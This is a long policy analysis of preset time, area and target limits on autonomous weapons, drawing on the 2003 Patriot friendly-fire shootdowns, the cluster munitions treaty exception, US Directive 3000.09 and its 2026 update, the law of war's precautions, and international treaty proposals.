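On 2 April, Patriot displayed the track of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to interference between radars. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order made them fire. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the missile's expected position, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

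The official summary differs on two points. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The operators became more confident because each report seemed to confirm the others. The summary did not explain how they could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's account offers an explanation, though Scharre notes that Army investigators never established why the interceptor tracked onto the F/A-18.

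If Hawley is right, stricter criteria would not have saved White, because a phantom track can have the exact speed and path of a ballistic missile and so fit even a very narrow profile. The interceptor's seeker then applied its own test, which was loose enough to accept an aircraft. A limit in the ground software does not restrict the final attack unless the interceptor's seeker applies it too.

#### Why the crews did not stop the launches

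People took part in both engagements. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in a mode that required human approval, and Scharre reports that the operator accepted the software's identification and authorised the launch. Before the F/A-18 was hit, the officer at the command post did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode.

In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army pointed to training. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced both training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, although he had warned in 1992 that relying on automatic mode was risky. He argues that a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice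 fully automated.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post because he had not aborted the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

Human involvement still had some value. Scharre points out that people could change how they used the system once they saw it was failing, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. After the second shootdown, which brought the deaths to three, the Air Force prevented further accidents by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its permission. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign.

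Human recognition is also unreliable without automation. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. This is strong evidence against assuming that a person at the trigger will recognise civilians. It does not show that software would do better, because CNA's figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate per person or object observed.

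#### The base-rate problem in practice

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board therefore judged its missile defence a substantial success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. With about 60 batteries operating, Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

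Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%, far below the 1% in the tank example. But Patriot made only 11 engagements, so these two were 18% of the total. The sortie count is a rough denominator, since some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Even so, a system can be right about almost every friendly aircraft it observes and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its attacks.

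Beyond target recognition, the Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair the IFF system, improve data exchange between air-defence units and give operators more control. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would add a geographic limit to the target limit. A corridor would protect an aircraft with a failed transponder, as long as the pilot stayed inside it and the battery crews knew the corridor's location.

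### The treaty exception for sensor-fuzed munitions

Sensor-fuzed munitions are among the few weapons for which a treaty specifies several preset limits. A SMArt 155 shell opens above the target area and releases two submunitions, which spin as they slowly descend and scan the ground in a narrowing spiral. If a submunition detects the heat and radar pattern of an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. If it finds no match, it should destroy itself.

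The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted a treaty that prohibits weapons which scatter explosive submunitions. Its definition leaves out a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
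- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The treaty sets these conditions to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from submunitions that fail to explode. The single-target requirement mainly serves the first purpose. The limits on number and weight rule out shells packed with small bomblets. The last two conditions give each submunition a short active life and a back-up, much like the rules for scattered mines.

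The number limit means that far fewer unexploded submunitions remain on the ground. An older US artillery shell, the M483A1, scatters 88 small grenades. If 5% of submunitions failed, 100 of these shells would leave about 440 live grenades, while 100 sensor-fuzed shells with two submunitions each would leave about 10 live submunitions. But the treaty does not limit how many shells a force may fire at once, so a large barrage could still put hundreds of searching submunitions over one district.

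The exception also sets no standard for how well the sensors must recognise a target. It requires a "single target object" but does not say that the object must be military, so a submunition that reliably picked out individual buses would meet the condition, although the general law of war would still prohibit attacking them. The exception sets no maximum failure rate for self-destruction either, whereas Amended Protocol II sets a 10% limit for scattered anti-personnel mines.

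These weapons also search a small area for a short time, which provides some further protection. A submunition searches a patch of ground a couple of hundred metres across for well under a minute, so a bus has little time to drive into view. A loitering munition with the same heat and radar sensors and the same target profile could search a much larger area for hours. It would come across many more civilian vehicles, so even a very low rate of false matches could produce several wrongful attacks.

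## What US Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets out how closely an autonomous weapon must keep to the time and place its users intended. It aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The Directive binds every part of the department, but it is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but as of early December the 2023 text was still the latest known public version.

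### The clause on time and area

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

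If a munition searches one area for one hour for air-defence radars and none switches on, it must either terminate the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. Termination requires only a timer and a mechanism that disarms the munition, sends it home or destroys it. To obtain input, the munition has to report to an operator, who has to understand the situation and send a reply that arrives before the munition attacks anything. If an enemy jams the link, the munition can comply only by terminating. Engineers who want to let operators extend a search therefore still have to build in a way to end it without them.

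Both options also depend on the weapon detecting that it has reached a limit. A timer reliably detects the time limit, but false satellite signals can mislead the weapon about its position, so that it leaves the permitted area without triggering either option. The Directive addresses this danger by requiring tests that show weapons work against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Its glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

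The glossary does not define "engagement", and how much the clause covers depends on when an engagement begins. If it begins at activation, which is when Boulanin and colleagues say the attack begins, the whole search has to fit into the intended hour. If it begins only when the munition has selected a radar, the clause covers little more than the final dive.

The clause does not explicitly mention target limits, though they might count as one of the "other" constraints. The Directive addresses them in its rules for senior review, which require officials to check that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets.

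### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits named | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Standard of proof | Measures will "ensure" compliance | Measures will "provide sufficient confidence" of it |
| If the weapon cannot comply | Terminate, or "seek" operator input | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |

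Adding a geographic area to the clause closed a gap. Under the 2012 wording, a munition that finished on time but 30 km from where the commander wanted it would have met the clause, though it might have broken other rules. Replacing "seek" with "obtain" also made the clause stricter. A weapon that sent a request for input over a jammed channel arguably met the old wording, but a request doesn't meet the new wording until someone answers it.

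The change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" weakens the requirement, at least on paper. The new wording reflects the limits of testing more accurately, because no test programme can ensure that a weapon will work as intended. Even 300 trials without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that a self-disarming mechanism fails in no more than about 1% of uses. But the Directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

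The glossary leaves similar room for judgment. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The Department of Defense adds that this does not mean pursuing the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but senior officials have to decide what is acceptable, and they do not have to publish their decision.

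#### The rule on lost links

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule and mentions "communications degradation" only in the glossary, as one possible cause of failure.

Removing the flat prohibition on drones choosing their own targets after losing their link changed less in practice than it appears to. A drone that does this has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text a weapon with such a mode normally needs senior approval. Neither version of the directive stops a drone from continuing towards a target that its operator has already chosen. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example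 of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition that could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its data link.

### What the clause leaves open

The Directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intends a nine-hour search of a whole province satisfies the clause if the weapon stays within that time and area. The clause keeps the weapon within the commander's intentions but does not require those intentions to be sensible. Other provisions partly address this by requiring anyone who authorises or operates the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

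A single fixed maximum may not suit every setting, since 10 km² might be far too large over a town and too small to be useful over open ocean. The department could instead set different limits for different surroundings. Without any figures, outsiders cannot tell what breadth of search the United States considers acceptable.

The clause also does not require anyone to watch the weapon after launch. The Directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the United States described the standard as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. That flexibility allows for the US argument that people can exercise judgment through limits they set before launch.

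The Directive comes closest to imposing a duty of oversight by applying the department's ethical principles for AI to any weapon with AI capabilities. The "governable" principle requires engineers to design the system so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that deployed systems can be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways. The principle does not mention a supervisor or a radio link, so an automatic mechanism that disarms a malfunctioning munition could arguably meet it, although a strict reading might require every such weapon to have an off-switch that works in flight.

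### Senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

At the first review, officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the weapon is designed to keep its engagements within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must be designed to terminate the engagement or obtain operator input. The officials also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for realistic tests, trained operators, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended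 ways.

The second checklist has no separate item on time and area limits, though the general clause still applies and a thorough reviewer would ask about them. A weapon could pass the first review with a good plan for ending its search, and the second checklist would not specifically require reviewers to ask how often the mechanism failed in tests.

#### Weapons that skip the review

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

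- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against time-critical or saturation attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against materiel.

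The second exemption matters most in practice because it covers the guns and missiles that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. It restricts the weapon's purpose ("local defense") and targets (materiel, meaning equipment rather than people), and it requires supervision. Its geographic limit is looser, because a weapon defending an installation may be networked and located elsewhere, and the Directive sets no maximum distance for "local" defence.

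The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader because it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or the defence to be local. Both exemptions allow attacks on equipment with people inside. The second exemption would cover supervised defensive weapons such as Patriot, whose crews killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

An exempt weapon must still comply with the clause on time and area and go through testing and legal review. The acquisition rules must also require a record of why the weapon qualifies for the exemption.

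| Weapon and use | Senior review under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|
| Missile fired at one radar that the operator has selected | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No, it is exempt |
| Munition that searches an area for any air-defence radar, with nobody watching | Yes |
| The same munition on the same attack, with a supervisor who can abort | Yes, because the supervised exemptions cover only defence |
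| Uncrewed aircraft that finds radars by itself and only jams them | No, it is exempt |
| Scattered mine with a four-hour timer | No, the Directive does not apply |

No preset limit on time or area, however tight, exempts a lethal autonomous weapon from review. A munition confined to one square kilometre of desert for five minutes needs the same two approvals as one that roams for hours. Human supervision can remove the need for review, but only when the weapon is also used defensively and against equipment. To that extent the Directive gives more weight to supervision than to limits fixed before launch, although officials can approve weapons that have only those limits.

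#### Changes that require a new review

Officials approve a weapon together with its intended uses. If the department modifies an approved weapon, it must review the weapon again when the algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

If officials approve a munition to attack the radars of warships on the open sea, that approval probably does not cover a later version that attacks radars near a port, because both the environment and the target set have changed. The limits on place and target therefore describe what the officials approved, as well as setting where and what the munition attacks.

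This list does not include the duration of a search or the size of the search area. If engineers keep the software and the target library but give the munition enough fuel to search for nine hours instead of one, they have not changed the algorithm or, on a narrow reading, the environment, but they may have changed the mission. Pentagon leaders worried about LOCAAS, a US munition, partly because its search might become larger or longer, which suggests that a longer search deserves a new review even if nothing else changes.

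Much also depends on the word "substantially", which the glossary does not define. A service can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a weapon needs review. The services must also monitor changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. This monitoring can detect a new enemy jammer or a shift in fighting from desert to city, but it works over months, so it cannot help if refugees stop beside a radar forty minutes into a search.

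#### How specific is a "specific target group"?

A weapon that attacks only a specific target group chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and so avoids senior review. Just Security questions how tightly the operator has to define that group. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

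At 40 km/h, a tank could travel about 13 km in those 20 minutes, so the worst-case search area is roughly 560 km². A drone hunting there for "those tanks" has to accept almost any tank it finds, because its sensors are unlikely to recognise the original ones. In practice, it is then attacking a class of object within an area, which is the same reason the radar-hunting munition is autonomous. The Directive does not set a maximum age for the sighting, although that would be a simple remedy.

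Whether a weapon is labelled semi-autonomous can also depend on policy alone. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends a weapon to function, so a drone may be able to do far more than its category suggests.

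### Mines

The Directive does not apply to mines, so the weapons with the most exact preset limits fall outside it. A scattered anti-personnel mine has to meet the failure-rate limits in Amended Protocol II but needs no senior review under the Directive. A loitering munition needs that review but does not have to meet the Protocol's failure-rate limits.

The Directive does not explain why it excludes mines, though an obvious possible reason is that they have their own treaties and US policy. The exclusion may still be hard to apply because the glossary does not define "mine". For example, whether a modern equivalent of CAPTOR, a mine that released a torpedo, needed senior review could depend on whether the Navy called it a mine.

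### Waivers and reports to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the senior officials involved in the process. The text does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver does not affect the clause on time and area, which is in a different paragraph, so the weapon should still finish within the intended limits, but the officials who would have checked its design may never do so.

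The 2012 text expressly said that the legal review could not be waived. The 2023 version omits that wording, though a separate provision still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The Directive does not require reports to Congress, but Congress has imposed reporting requirements by law. A December 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a change to the Directive. A law passed a year later requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law guarantees that the public will learn which weapons have passed review.

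NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would go beyond the Directive. It would write some of the Directive's testing rules into law and make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, though neither the bill nor the Directive specifies those levels.

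### Criticism and defence of the Directive

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, has criticised the policy since 2012. It argues that the department should have banned such weapons instead of creating a procedure to approve them, and that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a weaker standard than meaningful human control. It has also criticised the waiver and the fact that the Directive does not bind agencies outside the department, such as the CIA.

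The Directive's defenders accept that it is not a ban. In a 2022 CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen complained that people widely misread it as a ban or as a requirement that a human always be in the loop. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text and later moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has defended it as a way to make senior officials examine a new kind of weapon before the services build or field it. On this argument, a review can judge each weapon on its merits, whereas a ban would have to anticipate weapons that nobody has yet designed.

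Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official tasked with updating the Directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he also thinks Congress could usefully put the central role of humans in decisions about force into law. From someone who worked on the Directive, this is a notable concession that internal policy may be too easy to change.

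The defence is strongest on the quality of the process, since the checklists cover realistic testing, countermeasures and risks to non-targets. It is weaker on results because, without published decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have rejected a weapon for searching too large an area or approved one that should worry people.

The Directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. Public statements by the department have made this harder to understand. An official told NOTUS that the Directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Just Security says the natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and that it knows of no report to the contrary. The text supports the narrower conclusion that such weapons need senior approval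 or a waiver.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to issue an updated Directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum is dated 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September.

The lack of a public update is weak evidence that the department missed the deadline. It could have issued a restricted version or told only the congressional committees. It had already revised another important document on targeting that year without announcing it.

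The memorandum gives little detail about what the new text should contain. It calls for consistency with the administration's wider AI policy, parts of which are in tension. One aim is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials who want to move quickly might count two rounds of senior review among them. Another is that all AI the national security agencies adopt should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed.

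That definition, if applied strictly to weapons, would require more than the 2023 Directive does. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition without a working link, so preset limits alone would not make it controllable in flight. The department could read the definition more loosely and count inspecting data after the mission and then changing the software as monitoring and correction. The updated Directive would have to specify which reading applies.

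*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a memorandum that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This approach fits the 2023 clause, which makes the commander's intentions the standard for judging a weapon. It also makes the commander's choice of area and duration more important, because few people outside the chain of command will be able to question that choice.

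Just Security recommends clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. The department would explain how closely an operator must define a specific target group and where AI systems that plan attacks fit into the existing categories. Such systems could weaken a policy built around individual weapons. If planning software proposes the search area, time window and target profile, and a commander accepts all three in a few seconds, the munition may stay within its limits even though no one has thought much about them.

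#### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April, the department quietly revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the revision, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

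The first of these phrases resembles operator supervision in the Directive's terms. The second would leave preset limits as the main control once a weapon was in action. The chapter describes a possible future, so it does not authorise any weapon, and the Directive's review still applies. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

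#### The October 2026 GAO report

The Directive relies on the department's wider programme for responsible AI. Weapons that use AI must be consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and senior reviewers must check that they are. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) assessed the programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. By February, the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

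In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the pathway were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, and a council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. A reviewer who checks a weapon against the pathway is therefore using a standard that the department has not fully put into practice.

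GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

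Ten projects are a small sample. Some were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and an official may not know about monitoring that their project will have. Monitoring here means tracking a system's performance over time rather than watching each attack. Still, the Directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, because software tested in one environment may fail in another. Without that monitoring, commanders may keep using limits that no longer suit the conditions.

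#### A new command for autonomous warfare

While the update was pending, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with "service-like authorities" that would need action by Congress.

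The 2023 Directive requires the military departments, US Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to design weapons that allow human judgment and to submit them for senior review. Combatant commanders' duties mostly concern the weapons' use. If the new command both develops autonomous weapons and directs their use, an updated Directive will have to specify who in the command submits a weapon for review and who decides when a larger search area or a new target set requires another review.

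## What the law of war and proposed treaty rules ask of preset limits

The Directive requires an autonomous weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended, and the law of war restricts what the commander may intend. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Turkey has not joined it. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires both countries to spare civilians, but governments disagree about how closely customary rules match the protocol's wording.

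### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duty of distinction by prohibiting indiscriminate attacks, including those "not directed at a specific military objective". It also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. A commander who launches a radar-hunting munition does not choose a particular radar, so the target profile has to direct the attack at a military objective, while the geofence and timer help limit its effects.

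Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule, called proportionality, depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available, not on how the attack turned out. A strike that kills refugees does not necessarily breach the rule if nobody could have foreseen their arrival.

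Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. Amended Protocol II, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A tighter limit can be a feasible precaution. If a commander could cut the search from an hour to 20 minutes without losing military advantage, Article 57 gives a strong reason to do so.

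Neither article sets a maximum area or duration. The ICRC has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

### How large one attack can be

The proportionality rule applies to each attack, so a commander has to know where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not limit their size. If an attack starts when the crew activates the munition, as the joint SIPRI–ICRC report argued, a single legal judgment has to cover everything the munition might do within its preset area and time.

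When a search area is large, the average expected harm can be acceptable even if one of the possible strikes is not. Suppose a province contains ten enemy radars. Nine are in empty country, and the tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill about 20 people. If the munition is equally likely to find any of them, the expected toll is two deaths. A commander might accept that figure for an important radar, yet refuse to strike the one beside the flats if considering it separately. Planners can avoid this problem by drawing the search area to exclude the tenth radar. The figures only illustrate the effect of averaging, because the law sets no number of deaths that counts as excessive.

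Article 51 prohibits, as indiscriminate, any bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a town as one. Richard Moyes of the advocacy group Article 36 has argued that lawyers should not widen the concept of an attack to cover ever more separate uses of force, because people would then make fewer legal judgments about each one.

Armed forces need some room to treat several strikes as one attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole". If opening a safe air corridor requires destroying several radars, a commander can therefore count the value of the corridor. But there must be a limit to what counts as one attack, or a commander could weigh any number of civilian deaths against victory in the campaign.

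A longer search, like a larger search area, increases the range of circumstances the commander has to judge at launch. During a nine-hour search, a school beside a radar may be empty at first and full later. The commander has to judge both situations at launch, or divide the mission into shorter searches and judge each separately.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must cancel the attack or to whom the problem must be apparent. In 1977, diplomats could usually assume that a pilot, gunner or observer would be present. If nobody is monitoring a munition, its camera might clearly record refugees beside a targeted radar without any person knowing they are there.

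Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, both professors of international law, argued in a 2016 book chapter that the law requires people to keep exercising discretion while they use force. They draw on administrative law, which bars officials from committing to a decision in advance regardless of how the facts turn out. In their view, an armed force does this when it leaves the decision to a program. A carefully drawn search area would not solve the problem, because the commander drew it before the refugees arrived. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol gives this view some support, since it applies the duty to cancel an attack primarily to the people who carry it out.

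William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, thinks planners can sometimes complete the legal assessment before launch if they choose an area and a period in which it will remain valid, such as remote desert or open sea where they have good reason to expect no civilians. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that the law of war does not require a human in the loop. But they accepted that a commander must use a human-controlled weapon if one is available and would reduce civilian harm without sacrificing military advantage.

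The United Kingdom declared in 1998 that the duty applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". Under the rule in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

Experience with older weapons partly supports Boothby's case. An artillery shell cannot be recalled, and governments do not consider that a reason to treat artillery as unlawful. But a shell usually lands within about a minute, which leaves far less time for new facts to become apparent than a nine-hour search does.

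The British wording could let a force escape the duty to cancel an attack by building munitions with no abort link, since nobody would then have the practical possibility of cancelling. Article 57's rule on the choice of weapons closes much of this gap, because a commander who has a supervised munition and a working link would need a good military reason to launch an unwatched one near civilians.

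The disagreement therefore matters most when supervision is impossible, for example under heavy jamming. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument would rule out launching the weapon, while Boothby's would allow it if the limits were tight enough. On land, they may have to be very tight, because people can reach a radar within minutes of the last check. Boothby's argument is convincing for deep water or empty desert but much less so for a town. No international court has decided how the duty applies to an autonomous weapon.

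### What the ICRC asked for in 2021

In May 2021, the ICRC called for new binding rules that would make these general duties more precise. It wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to ban those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it asked for a combination of:

- limits on the type of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature;
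- limits on the duration, area and scale of use;
- limits on the situations of use, such as allowing the weapon only where no civilians are present;
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The ICRC asks for both limits and supervision. A munition with only one of these, however strict, would fall short of the ICRC's position.

The ICRC's 2021 position is hard to meet for a force that expects jamming. It would apparently rule out an unsupervised anti-radar munition even over empty sea. The 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report was slightly more permissive because it allowed a narrow exception for attacks on objects when the user is certain that no protected person is at risk. The 2021 position is easier to apply because a commander does not have to establish that certainty, but it also rules out some attacks that would probably harm no civilians.

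### What governments have proposed

In 2023, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles to the UN expert talks. They based their prohibitions on existing law, for example by ruling out autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. They treated limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways for states to comply with that law. Under this approach, supervision is another possible precaution, which commanders need only where the general rules require it.

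The United States has also resisted a separate standard of human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, US diplomats said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. They objected that governments interpret such phrases differently, and they preferred to spell out existing duties and specific measures for meeting them. The complaint about vague wording is reasonable, but a precise list of measures could still require supervision, and US diplomats have not proposed that.

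Many governments want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, but they do not all agree on which to ban. In 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A munition that a commander launches into a defined area would probably be restricted rather than banned under that proposal. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The munition's status would then depend on whether preset limits count as meaningful control.

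UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban by 2026 on lethal systems that function "without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with the law of war. A commander who sets an area and a time limit exercises some control but no oversight after launch, so this wording also leaves doubt about whether preset limits are enough.

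China suggested in a 2022 working paper that states ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, a timer might be enough to exclude it. China described an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time. A munition that ends its own search after an hour but accepts no abort command seems to fit neither category.

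Russia wants no new prohibitions or restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that human control was important for complying with the law but that each state should choose what form that control takes. His statement is in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a UN transcript produced by speech-recognition software.

| Proposal | New prohibitions | Role of preset limits | Role of supervision |
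|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people | Required | Required as well |
| United States and partners, 2023 | Based on existing law | Measures for complying with existing law | One possible precaution |
| France, Germany and others, 2022 | Weapons completely outside human control and a chain of command | Part of keeping human control | Depends on the form of control |
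| China, 2022 | "Unacceptable" weapons only | A timer may take a weapon out of the banned category | Acceptable weapons can be suspended at any time |
| Russia, 2026 | None | Each state decides | Each state decides |

### The expert group's draft of December 2025

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts took up these proposals in its work from 2024 to 2026 on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be binding. Experts had already met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the new wording in a draft that he revised after each round of talks.

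The version dated 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained detailed provisions on preset limits. States should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting:

- the types of target;
- the duration of the operation;
- its geographical scope;
- the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself.

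A limit on the number of engagements has little effect on a munition that destroys itself in its first attack. It would matter for an uncrewed aircraft with eight missiles, which could otherwise make the same mistake eight times before anyone noticed.

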